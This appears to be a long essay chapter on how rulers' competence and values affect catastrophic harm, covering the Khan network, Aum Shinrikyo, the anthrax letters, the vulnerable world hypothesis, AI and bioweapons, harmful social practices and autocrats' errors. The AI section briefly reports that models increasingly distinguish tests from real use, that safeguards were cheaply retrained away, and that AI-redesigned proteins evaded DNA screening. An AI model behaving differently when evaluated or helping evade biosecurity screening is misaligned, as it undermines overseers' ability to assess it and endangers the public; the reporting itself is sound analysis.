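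The custody problem also returns when a secretive regime falls, because new rulers can't guard material their predecessors hid from everyone. In August 2026, Vindobona's *IAEA Expresses Concern* (2026) reported the discovery of nuclear material in Syria, where a transitional government had replaced Bashar al-Assad's.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb, using designs he had taken from his job in the Netherlands in the 1970s. From the late 1980s until 2003, he and a network of foreign businessmen sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The case shows that private dealers could trade in a nuclear state's most valuable secrets for about fifteen years, although their customers were governments rather than terrorist groups.

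In February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said he had acted without the government's approval. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him, kept him under house arrest and did not let foreign investigators question him. Khan later retracted the confession and said senior officers had known.

Pakistan's leaders could have been unaware of Khan's sales. They had given him a secret budget and very little supervision so that he could buy parts abroad that other countries did not want Pakistan to have, which would have made side deals easy to hide. It is harder to believe that nobody in the army noticed heavy equipment leaving the country. Pakistan was also getting missile technology from North Korea at about the same time, which gave the state a motive for Khan's trade with that country. The leaders may have known about sales to some customers but not others. Ignorance may also have been partly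 deliberate, since a general who never asked what else Khan was selling could keep the bomb programme going and avoid responsibility.

In the 1980s the United States chose to keep sending aid to Pakistan despite strong evidence of its bomb programme, because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Later, American and British intelligence watched Khan's network for several years before moving against it. In October 2003 they arranged the interception of a ship carrying enrichment equipment to Libya. Waiting let the sales continue, but it also showed them who else was involved, so the gamble was not obviously a bad one.

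### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, made its own weapons, so detecting its work mattered more than guarding existing weapons. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes how the cult began in 1987 and grew to more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and in their twenties and thirties. After it failed to win political power in 1990, its leaders went from predicting the end of the world to trying to bring it about. They set up chemical and biological weapons programmes and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium.

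The police had several chances to stop Aum. In November 1989 cult members murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby son while he was preparing a case against the cult. There was a cult badge in the family's flat, but the police treated the case as a disappearance. In June 1994 the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, eventually killing eight people. For months investigators suspected a local man whose wife was one of the victims. By New Year's Day 1995 a newspaper had reported chemical traces of sarin near the cult's main compound. The police planned a raid for 22 March, but on 20 March the cult attacked the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

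Some of this was simple error, since by January 1995 the police had far more evidence than they should have needed to search the compound. But Japan had also chosen to restrain its police. The state had persecuted religious groups before 1945, the post-war constitution protected them strongly, and officers were wary of investigating a registered religion. A more intrusive force might have caught Aum in 1989, but it might also have harassed many harmless sects.

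The cult's own blunders limited the number of deaths. Its leaders rushed the subway attack because they expected a police raid, and the sarin was of poor quality. Their attempts with biological weapons apparently hurt nobody, although they had money, laboratories and science graduates. Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend, who wrote that police found enough sarin to kill more than four million people, but that figure assumes every dose reaches a victim.

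### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher, but later cleared him, and the government paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. The FBI then concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

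In 2011, a US National Research Council committee found the genetic evidence consistent with the FBI's view that the spores came from a flask Ivins controlled, but said the science alone could not establish their source. The rest of the case is circumstantial, and some of his former colleagues never accepted it. Ivins remains the most likely suspect, but doubt about his guilt is reasonable.

Which link failed depends on who sent the anthrax letters. If it was Ivins, the government had vetted the attacker, trained him and supplied the anthrax, and export controls could not have stopped him. If it was someone else, nobody knows where custody broke down. In either case the government plainly did not want the attack, though it had accepted some risk by keeping dangerous organisms to develop vaccines. After the attack it spent heavily on biodefence, and more laboratories began to handle such organisms.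 This may well have been worth doing, but if the number of laboratories quadruples, each has to become about four times as safe to keep the total risk the same.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In all these cases only a few people had the means to kill on a large scale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked what would happen if a great many did. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself. Davidson lists the hypothesis among the things humans are likely to handle badly. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the features of the present world that Bostrom thinks would have to change: governments' limited capacity to stop people before they act, their limited capacity to govern globally, and the wide variety of people's motives. In one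 thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy for individuals to make.

Bostrom's main aim is not to prove his vulnerable world hypothesis. Nielsen calls a cheap technology that could end humanity a "recipe for ruin" and says nobody yet knows of one.

If a discovery made weapons of mass destruction easy to build, a ruler would have to be extremely competent to prevent an attack. Suppose 100 million people could build such a weapon and one in a million of them wanted to, which makes 100 attackers. If the police had a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To reduce that to 1%, the police would need a 99.99% chance of stopping each attacker. The police who missed Aum Shinrikyo were far below both standards.

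A ruler would also have to recognise the danger in time, and experts may not help. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. The ruler would then have to persuade every other government to act, because one careless country might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Good values would not make any of this easy, so the hypothesis, if true, gives a good deal of support to Davidson's point about competence.

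The powers needed to meet these demands are themselves dangerous. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* quotes Bostrom's view that a general defence would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Its title refers to the worry that a bad ruler who inherited such a system would have everything he needed for total control. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that worldwide surveillance makes totalitarianism more likely, including a kind that could last indefinitely.

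Suppose surveillance cuts the chance of devastation over a century from 10% to 2% but raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 1% to 6%. It is worth having only if permanent tyranny is less than 1.6 times as bad as devastation. Even well-meaning rulers could do harm with it. For example, a system that wrongly flagged 0.1% of eight billion people would make suspects of eight million innocent people.

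Someone who accepts the hypothesis can reply that doing without these powers is also risky. Governments may be able to monitor a few materials or machines instead of everyone, but only if the dangerous technology depends on something scarce, as nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium or plutonium.

### AI and biological weapons

A group like Aum needs expertise, which is scarce, but AI may make it more common. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests had not allowed them to rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This does not show that any novice could now succeed, but the stakes are high enough to justify precautions even if the probability is low. The report adds that models have become better at distinguishing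 tests from real use, so a test that finds no danger is now weaker evidence that a model is safe.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that systems that help researchers analyse biological data may lower the barriers to harmful experiments, but it describes the performance of leading systems as uneven. It attributes the risk to how capable tools interact with fallible institutions.

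The earlier chain gives a rough idea of how AI could raise the risk. If AI increased the share of groups able to make a working weapon from one in ten to one in two, one loss in 160 would end in an attack, instead of one in 800, unless governments did better at another link. Nielsen expects governments to cope in the short run, since institutions usually adapt to new technologies as problems appear. He doubts that they can keep adapting if AI becomes much more capable than people and progress comes in sudden jumps.

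Safeguards on one company's model achieve little if people can get similar help elsewhere. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained a freely available model to be far more helpful for dangerous purposes, for only a few hundred dollars.

Someone with good advice may still have to buy made-to-order DNA, and suppliers can check both the order and the customer. This is much less intrusive than watching everyone, but it has gaps. Screening began as voluntary, and a company that skips it saves money. The American framework of 2024 applied only to researchers with federal funding, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign some proteins of concern so that the screening software then in use missed them. Updated software caught most of the redesigned versions, but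 not all. Universal screening would cost very little compared with an epidemic, so it is hard to see what aim a government serves by leaving it voluntary.

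## Why harmful practices persist

A government could make DNA screening compulsory within a year or two if it wanted to. But some harmful practices have lasted for centuries, sometimes against the wishes of powerful rulers. For about a thousand years, Chinese parents crippled their daughters by binding their feet. There are four main explanations for why such practices survive, and they predict different reactions when people learn the facts.

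| Why the practice persists | What people do when they learn it is harmful | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| They have false beliefs about its effects | They stop | Accurate facts |
| They are wrong about what others approve of | Not much, because many already disliked it | Finding out what others think |
| They can't carry out a reform | They want to stop but carry on | Money, staff or a way to act together |
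| It benefits them, or they don't care who suffers | They carry on, or avoid the facts | Different incentives, or different people in charge |

A ruler's competence gap includes false beliefs of either kind, which are failures of information, and the inability to carry out a reform, which is a failure of execution. The values gap includes self-interest and indifference. Most harmful practices have several causes.

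### Mayors who learned what works

Brazil's mayors are useful for testing whether ignorance is the problem, because there are thousands of them and each has power over local policy. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 mayors who attended a convention in 2016. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Interviewers phoned the towns 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders.

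Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors invited to a session on research with all those not invited, because the mayors who chose to attend may have been keener than the rest. They then scaled up the difference to allow for invited mayors who stayed away. They estimate that attending raised the chance that a town sent reminders by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%. The 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the effect could be much smaller or larger.

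Ignorance therefore probably stopped some towns from using a good policy. But by these figures, more than half of the mayors who attended still didn't send reminders. This was also an easy policy to adopt, since the letters are cheap, annoy few people and bring in money that mayors want.

In a separate experiment, 764 officials guessed how much a programme for young children would raise test scores, and then saw the result of a real study. On average they moved about a third of the way from their guess to the result, though about a quarter didn't move at all. They also gave too little weight to the study's size. If reliability depends only on size, a sample 10.9 times as large should get 10.9 times as much weight, relative to the official's earlier belief. The officials gave it only 1.8 times as much. This looks like poor judgement rather than self-deception, because Hjort and colleagues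 found little sign that officials favoured good news or results that confirmed their views. However, few of the officials had much to lose from the answer.

### Cities that ignored their own trials

Governments do not always act on the results of trials they have run themselves, so ignorance cannot be the whole problem. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes, such as a clearer letter about an unpaid fine. City staff helped design the trials, and the team presented the results to them afterwards.

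The cities adopted the new version after only 27% of the trials. The strength of the evidence made little difference, as cities adopted 30% of the changes that had clearly worked and 25% of those that seemed to have made things worse. Whether the city had already been sending something similar mattered much more. Cities kept the new version in 14 of the 21 trials that changed an existing letter or email, but in only 6 of the 52 that introduced a new one.

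DellaVigna and colleagues attribute most of this gap to inertia. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for sending it, so changing the words is easy. Cities that tested a new letter had to set up a routine after the trial, and most didn't. Nobody assigned old and new letters at random, so an unmeasured difference could explain part of the gap. But the gap was just as large within a single city, and it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Forgetting doesn't explain it either. In 14 of 15 cases, staff who said they remembered the results years later were right.

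When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help most, the employees chose support from decision-makers and rated stronger evidence among the least useful things. If a mayor wants people to pay their fines and nobody gets round to sending the letter, that is a failure of execution, but she may not have made a mistake if she decided that her staff had more important things to do. The cities got only a third of the available improvement, but even the full improvement was less than 3 percentage points on average.

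### Mistakes about what other people think

In Saudi Arabia, where fewer than 15% of women had jobs in 2017, husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives worked. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous questionnaire, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But about three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their group agreed.

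The researchers then told half of the men the true number. At the end, each man could choose a gift card or a service that would help his wife find a job. Of the men who had been told, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. The increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men reported that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The sample was too small to show whether more of the women got jobs.

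Some of the men changed their behaviour after learning that their neighbours were less likely to disapprove of women working than they had thought, even though they had learned nothing new about its effects.

Some men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check this, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national survey in which some men reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with. By comparing lists with and without the statement about women, they estimated that 80% agreed with it, almost the same as when they asked directly. A survey of students at King Saud University, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely replicated the misperception, but found markedly different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family. A man can think that women should be allowed to work and still prefer that his own wife didn't, so the 87%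 probably overstates how ready these men were for change.

The misperceptions were largest among men who rarely discussed the subject. Frightened people talk less freely, so repression could help preserve a practice that few people want. A ruler can share these misperceptions and enforce a rule to please a public that privately dislikes it.

### Footbinding and genital cutting

Some practices might survive even if everybody judges their neighbours correctly. Mackie (1996) argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that footbinding was one of these, and that infibulation, the most severe form of female genital cutting, is another. In his account, parents followed these practices because their daughters could not otherwise marry well. "They do it because they love their daughters," he says in UC San Diego's *It takes a village or 10*.

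Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, give a simple version of the theory. A successful marriage is worth b to a family, and cutting a daughter costs c. Families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both follow the same practice. If a share x of families cut their daughters, a family that cuts gets bx − c on average, and a family that doesn't gets b(1 − x). Cutting is the better choice when

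x > (b + c) / 2b

Suppose b is 10 and c is 2, which puts the threshold at 60%. If everyone cuts, each family gets 8. If everyone stopped, each would get 10, but a family that stops alone gets nothing. But if just over 40% of families stop together, the others do better by stopping too.

This would explain why footbinding lasted so long and then ended so quickly. China's Manchu rulers opposed it and banned it in 1665, with frightening penalties, and again in 1847, but both bans failed completely. The rulers knew what was happening and wanted to stop it, so their failure was one of execution. From 1874, reformers set up societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet, so daughters with natural feet could find husbands. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the rate of footbinding fell from 94% in 1899 to zero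 in 1919.

China was changing in many other ways during those years, so the timing doesn't prove that the pledges ended footbinding. But Mackie proposed trying pledges against genital cutting, and in 1998 learned that villages in Senegal had come up with a similar pledge on their own and that it was spreading.

#### The evidence from Sudan

If the simple theory is right, either nearly every family in a community cuts its daughters or almost none do. Efferson and colleagues tested this on about 2,300 girls starting school in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents might lie about cutting, so the researchers used the girls' routine medical examinations. Doctors asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for cutting. Photographers also took pictures of the girls' feet, because families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, and traces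 stay on her toenails for weeks.

One community had a rate of 100%. The other 44 had a spread of lower rates, with no gap separating communities that cut from those that didn't. A test of 2,260 adults' attitudes also found a single cluster of opinion. It should have found two if communities contained separate groups that married among themselves, one that cut and one that didn't.

The simple theory seems wrong for Gezira. Mackie's defenders could reply that these 44 communities were all in the middle of abandoning the practice. That is possible, but the theory implies a quick change, so it would be odd to find them all halfway through at once. The theory may still be right about places where a practice was almost universal, as footbinding was in much of China. Efferson and colleagues also stress that marriage matters to some families, since people in every community said they would refuse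 a match because of the other family's practice.

In *Persistent norms and tipping points*, Novak tested another theory with data on 7,500 women in Burkina Faso. Some families may stop cutting when a tenth of their neighbours have stopped, while others wait for nearly everyone. A community can then settle at an intermediate rate of cutting, and there may be no tipping point. Public pledges would be less useful there. As Vogt told the University of Zurich, a declaration might only gather families already inclined to stop, while the rest continue for private reasons.

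Neither the convention theory nor the idea that people misjudge their neighbours easily explains findings from south-central Ethiopia. Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,163 adults there for *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*. Only 6.3% wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and almost 90% thought others in their area would disapprove of it. Yet people who favoured cutting tended to talk to, respect or borrow money from others who favoured it, which suggests they were influencing each other. The 6.3% may be too low, because cutting is illegal and people have reason to hide their support. An indirect survey of the same population in 2016 found 22% support.

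A government that wants to end cutting therefore needs to know why families in a particular place do it. If families are waiting for each other to stop, the government should help them stop together. If they have different private reasons, it will have to persuade them separately.

### Moral error

People who defend a harmful practice may also be mistaken about what is right. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that every society, including ours, is probably committing some serious and widespread wrong without realising it, and that many ordinary people share responsibility for it.

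One of his arguments is that almost every past society did things that now seem monstrous, such as keeping slaves or persecuting people for their religion, while most of its members thought they were behaving decently. It would therefore be surprising if ours were the first to get everything right.

Williams also argues that there are too many ways to go wrong. A society has to work out who counts morally, what is good for them, and what it owes to foreigners, prisoners, animals and future generations. Suppose there are 20 such questions, and we have a 95% chance of being right about each. If the answers are independent, our chance of being right about all of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

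Our answers are probably not independent, because a society that thinks carefully about one question is likely to think carefully about others. Past reforms may also have dealt with the worst wrongs. But Williams is probably right, because we would need to be extremely reliable on every question to avoid the conclusion.

Whether moral blindness is a failure of competence depends on what the ruler wants. One ruler may want to do what is right, but wrongly believe that some of his subjects don't matter. Better moral reasoning would lead him to change his laws, so by his own aims the laws are a mistake. Another ruler who passes the same laws because he wants only his own people to flourish, and doesn't care whether this is right, has made no error. As with Stalin, we can't tell which is which from their decisions alone, though we might from how they react to a good argument.

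### Slavery and factory farming

Defenders of American slavery believed, or said they believed, that enslaved people were content and couldn't look after themselves if freed. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Louisiana doctor, described running away as a symptom of a mental illness. These false beliefs were very convenient for slaveholders and are unlikely to have been the main cause of slavery. Slave states organised patrols to catch runaways and passed laws against teaching slaves to read, which would have been unnecessary if enslaved people had been content.

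Some slaveholders didn't deceive themselves. Patrick Henry, a leader of the American Revolution, wrote in 1773 that he couldn't justify owning slaves and kept them because living without them would be inconvenient. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million in compensation, which addressed their financial interests rather than their beliefs.

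But argument did persuade some people to give up valuable property. In the mid-eighteenth century the Quaker preacher John Woolman visited fellow Quakers across the American colonies and urged them to free their slaves. In 1776 the main Quaker body in Philadelphia barred its members from owning slaves. These Quakers already believed that God was present in everyone, so slavery was an error by their own standards, though they had taken about a century to admit it.

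Factory farming is harder to judge, because people still disagree about how much animal suffering matters. The world's farmers raise and kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and many of these animals spend their lives in crowded sheds or cages. Some people who buy the meat have false beliefs about how the animals live or what they can feel, and these beliefs are convenient for them, as the slaveholders' were.

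Ignorance and indifference don't fully explain why people buy these products. In 2018 Californians voted by a large majority to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, though many of them must have been buying such eggs. Part of the problem was that people had no way to act together. One shopper who pays more for better eggs makes almost no difference, while a law makes everyone change at once. Several American states have also made it a crime to film secretly on farms, though courts have struck down some of these laws. Farm owners would have had less reason to hide how they treat their animals if they thought nobody cared.

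### Convenient ignorance

Many people prefer not to know whether they are hurting others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang describe an experiment in which players could find out, at no cost, whether the choice that paid them most would hurt another player. Many chose not to look. Players made selfish choices more often in this version than in one where everyone knew the effects.

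On one view, this kind of ignorance is a fault of values, because people who really cared would have looked, and those who didn't will find a new excuse if somebody disproves the old one. On the opposing view, the ignorance itself contributes to the harm, whatever we think of the people who avoided looking. People behaved better when they couldn't avoid the truth, so better inquiry would have prevented some of the harm.

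An example shows what each view gets right. Suppose a slave owner gains 10 from slavery and the people he enslaves lose 100, but he has persuaded himself that it does them no harm. If he gives their losses 5% of the weight he gives his own, he will keep them enslaved even after he learns the truth, because he counts their loss as only 5, which is less than his gain. If he gives their losses 20% of the weight, he will free them once he learns the truth, because he then counts their loss as 20.

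A captor who would free his captives if he knew the truth may avoid learning it, even when he easily could, because he doesn't want to feel guilty, just as a ruler may prefer not to hear about a famine. The harm still belongs in the competence gap, because knowing the truth would change what the captor does. But he will avoid the facts as long as he can, so the remedy has to be a critic he can't silence.

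### A secure ruler who means well

A ruler who is secure in power and wants everyone to flourish can still be badly wrong about something. His security helps him in one way, because he gives up little by being generous and so has less reason than a slaveholder to believe convenient things. The Brazilian study offers a little support for this. Mayors who couldn't run for re-election were about as likely as other mayors to attend the session, and seemed about as likely to adopt the letters, so politicians may not need to fear voters in order to learn.

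But entrenched power also removes most of what has corrected moral errors in the past. From 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. Abolitionists could still publish newspapers in the North, campaign against members of Congress and wait for new ones. If a single permanent ruler had refused to listen, they would have had nobody else to persuade. Foreign disapproval helped the campaign against footbinding, but a ruler of the whole world would face no foreign disapproval. A ruler whom nobody can overrule can also continue a disastrous policy after hearing the criticism, as Mao did in 1959.

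Harmful practices can also persist when one ruler stays in power for a long time, because his beliefs, right or wrong, stay in force. Suppose each new ruler has a 20% chance of recognising and ending an inherited wrong. After ten rulers, the chance that one of them has ended it is about 89%. If one man rules for the whole period and decides only once, the chance is 20%. He might reconsider, though, and new rulers can abolish good laws as well as bad ones.

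Powerful people find it especially hard to notice when they are wrong about whose interests matter, because the same mistake affects whose complaints they take seriously. A ruler who thought that slaves were naturally childish could dismiss what they said about their own treatment, and animals can't describe how they are treated.

Williams recommends that societies work to find their own moral errors and stay flexible enough to correct them. A well-meaning ruler who took this seriously would protect his critics, let different regions try different laws, and avoid irreversible decisions. He might also ask an AI system to help with his moral reasoning, if he let it disagree with him. He has good reason to do all of this, because he wants people to flourish and may be wrong about how.

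He might still refuse, because he fears that his critics would one day undo the good he has done. That fear is reasonable if he is right about what is good. But slaveholders and persecutors were often just as sure, so his confidence is very weak evidence that he is right.

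## When a ruler's errors limit the harm

Correcting a ruler's mistakes helps his subjects if he means well, but it may hurt them if he is cruel, because his mistakes can keep him from doing the harm he intends. In the flooded town, 20 people survived because the murderous ruler's map was wrong. Aum Shinrikyo would have killed many more commuters if its sarin had been purer.

### Autocrats who lost power by mistake

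Treisman's study of democratisation is the largest collection of errors that may have helped a ruler's subjects. He began with 316 episodes and excluded 46 in which he could find no real democratic reform. He summarised the events of each of the remaining 270, using more than 2,000 histories, memoirs, diaries and news reports in total. For each episode, he asked whether the ruler or others in the ruling group had made any of ten kinds of mistake, and whether it had helped bring about democracy. For each mistake, he had to name a better choice the regime could have made. He rated his confidence from 1 ("very probably no") to 5 ("very probably yes") and counted only ratings of 4 or 5.

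Mistakes contributed to 74% of the episodes on average, with a range of 67% to 85% across eight definitions of democratisation. In 23% the ruler seems to have chosen reform deliberately, and in 3% he lost power without having made a clear mistake.

| Kind of mistake | Average share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% |
| Violence that strengthened the opposition | 22% |
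| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% |
| A major failure of domestic policy | 18% |
| A major failure of foreign policy | 17% |
| Splitting the regime's civilian supporters | 15% |
| Refusing concessions that would have calmed people | 13% |
| Too little repression or surveillance | 12% |
| Concessions that strengthened the opposition | 10% |
| Trusting somebody who turned out to be a reformer, or weak | 8% |

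(The shares add up to more than 74% because half of the episodes involved at least two mistakes.)

General Leopoldo Galtieri, Argentina's military ruler, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 to restore the army's honour and distract people from the economy. He thought a British response "absolutely improbable". Britain retook the islands, the defeat divided the army, and the generals soon gave up power. In Guatemala in 1944, the official count gave government candidates about 4,000 more votes than people had cast, and disgusted officers overthrew the dictator.

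Historians can easily read error into a ruler's fall. Treisman's list includes both too much repression and too little, and both too many concessions and too few, so a historian can suggest that a fallen ruler should have done the opposite of whatever he did. Most rulers also make some mistakes. An autocrat who faced ten hard decisions and had a 90% chance of getting each one right would have a 65% chance of making at least one mistake, whether or not he then fell. Treisman requires evidence that the mistake contributed to the outcome, but this is much harder to judge than whether the mistake happened. Because he did not study autocrats who survived, he can't show that they made fewer mistakes.

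As a precaution, he rejected about 7% of the possible mistakes because avoiding them would have required a different earlier history. Counting only mistakes made within three years of the change lowers the total from 74% to 71%. A research assistant who coded 14 randomly chosen episodes without seeing his results attributed 12 to mistakes, as he had, though the assistant used the same sources. The best evidence comes from advice that rulers received at the time. Before the French revolution of 1848, King Louis-Philippe's premier begged him to give the vote to another fifty or a hundred thousand people, but the king refused and lost his throne.

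The 3% figure for unavoidable falls still looks too low. In his essay for Asterisk, Treisman describes a president of Ecuador who resigned amid strikes and protests as the Great Depression wrecked the economy, and finds it hard to think of anything that could have saved him. Depressions and lost wars have brought down many governments, and some of those rulers must have handled a bad situation well. Even if mistakes account for nearer half of the cases, they have still helped end many autocracies.

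Many of these errors also hurt people. In Bangladesh in 1990, the killing of several students and a professor set off the protests that brought down President Ershad. The Falklands War killed about 900 people. Galtieri's blunder did give Argentines a government they could vote out, but it came too late to save most of the 9,000 or more citizens the generals had killed, mainly in the 1970s.

### Armies that cannot stage a coup

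An autocrat may weaken his own army on purpose to protect himself from his officers, a practice called coup-proofing. Saddam, for example, limited training and coordination. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) explains how well autocrats' armies fight by how they promote officers, train, organise command and handle information. She contrasts regimes that coup-proof their armies with those that have little to fear from their officers and have ambitious aims abroad. Coup-proofing need not be an error, since a ruler may care more about surviving than about winning battles.

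Iraq, one of Talmadge's cases, invaded Iran in 1980 with a large, badly run army and got stuck. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam let his generals train properly and make more of their own decisions. In April 1988 they retook Faw in less than two days, and Iran accepted a ceasefire that summer. The army's greater competence helped to end the war, but it also made it easier for Saddam to invade Kuwait two years later.

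Coup-proofing restrains an aggressive ruler only if he knows how weak his army is. Suppose he gains 10 by winning a war and loses 10 by losing it, so he attacks if he thinks his chance of winning is above 50%. A good army would give him a 70% chance, while his coup-proofed one gives him 40%. If he knows this, he doesn't attack. If his officers tell him the chance is still 70%, he attacks and probably loses. The measures that weaken the army also tend to hide its weakness from him, because officers who can't speak freely can't report that the army is in poor shape.

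A weak army can also tempt other countries to attack. Stalin's purge of his officers in 1937–38 removed many of his best commanders, and the Red Army's poor performance in Finland encouraged Hitler to think he could beat it. In 1941 the Germans captured about three million Soviet soldiers, most of whom died in captivity. Historians disagree about how much the purge contributed to this disaster, since the army was also growing too fast and Stalin had ignored warnings of the attack. But Stalin's fear of his own army harmed his soldiers, and a more capable Red Army might have deterred a much more murderous regime.

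Coup-proofing also does little to protect unarmed people. The incompetence it causes protects a well-armed neighbour, because beating another army takes coordination and initiative, but even a badly trained unit can massacre a village.

### Cruel and fanatical rulers

The case against competence is strongest for rulers who want people to suffer. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, call people malevolent if they score very high on at least some of four traits: manipulativeness, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. One common test of psychopathy measures two groups of characteristics, the first including cruelty and lack of guilt, and the second including impulsiveness and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think somebody who scores high only on the first group is probably more dangerous than somebody who scores high on both, because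 impulsive psychopaths often end up in prison, while a patient one stays out of trouble, hides what he is like and may rise to lead a government. Althaus and Baumann therefore think extremely intelligent sadists would pose risks that outweigh any likely benefit from their intelligence.

The historical evidence for this is suggestive at best. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had such traits, but Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in others. Althaus and Baumann also note that psychopathy is associated with extreme risk-taking. A cruel ruler who takes such risks may destroy himself sooner, but he may kill many people in the process.

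Mikhail Gorbachev's case is hard to explain by values or errors alone. Treisman counts him among the rulers who lost power by mistake, because he meant to revive the Communist Party but destroyed it. Althaus and Baumann list him among the autocrats whose kinder personalities may explain their better policies. Both could be right, since his errors weakened the regime, and a crueller man who had made the same errors might have killed far more people trying to save it.

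Althaus's later work is about fanatics, who may have quite ordinary personalities. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines them by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into good and evil camps, and their willingness to use any means. It finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. However, the list deliberately leaves out famines judged accidental, so we can't use it to tell whether aims have killed more people than errors have.

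A fanatic's aims may rest on a mistake, such as the belief that a minority is plotting to destroy everyone else. But a real fanatic treats doubt as a sin and won't look at the evidence. He may also have come to value persecuting the minority for its own sake, in which case learning that there was no plot wouldn't stop him.

For this reason, Althaus's note *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* ranks malevolence and fanaticism above biases and limited intelligence as dangers to the long-term future. Fanatics resist correction that a biased person may welcome, and a sadist may have no false belief to correct. The note acknowledges that some people with cruel urges would get rid of them if they could. People also leave cults, and most Germans eventually gave up Nazism, but only after defeat and occupation, and nobody knows how many would have done so through reflection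 alone.

Some evidence suggests that extreme wishes are fairly common. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11–14% of those in the United States, Britain and Pakistan both wanted to create a hell, if none existed, to punish evil people forever and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, the figure was 19–25%. Survey answers don't commit anyone to act, and many of these people might recoil if they had to carry out the wish. But a ruler who meant it would become more dangerous as his planning improved.

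Such a ruler could get that improvement from an AI system that faithfully did what he wanted. *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) lists ways a malevolent person might come to control one. He could build it himself, steal the leading laboratory's work, or take over from a position inside the laboratory or a government. Each route takes skill, so he could fail through incompetence, which would protect everyone else.

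Fanatics' dogma can make them less capable of doing harm. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the Nazi atomic programme failed partly because the regime rejected "Jewish physics". That was probably a minor cause, since German physicists kept using the theories, but the regime had also driven out scientists who then helped build the American bomb. Dogma doesn't reliably limit harm, though, because a fanatical regime can exempt the fields it needs for power. Nazi Germany still built the V-2 rocket, and the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb under Stalin.

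People who are not fanatics can also be dangerous. A reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points to the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66. Western governments, which saw themselves as defending freedom, encouraged the killing and provided intelligence that made it easier.

### When a competent tyrant does less harm

Even cruel rulers do much of their damage by accident. Mao didn't need a famine to produce more steel, and Stalin wanted a larger harvest in 1932. A nuclear war that began with a false alarm would kill a tyrant's subjects and ruin the tyrant too. Galtieri would have left the Falklands alone if he had been better informed. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites as a fanatic's blunder, led to the fall of a brutal empire, but only after nearly four more years of war.

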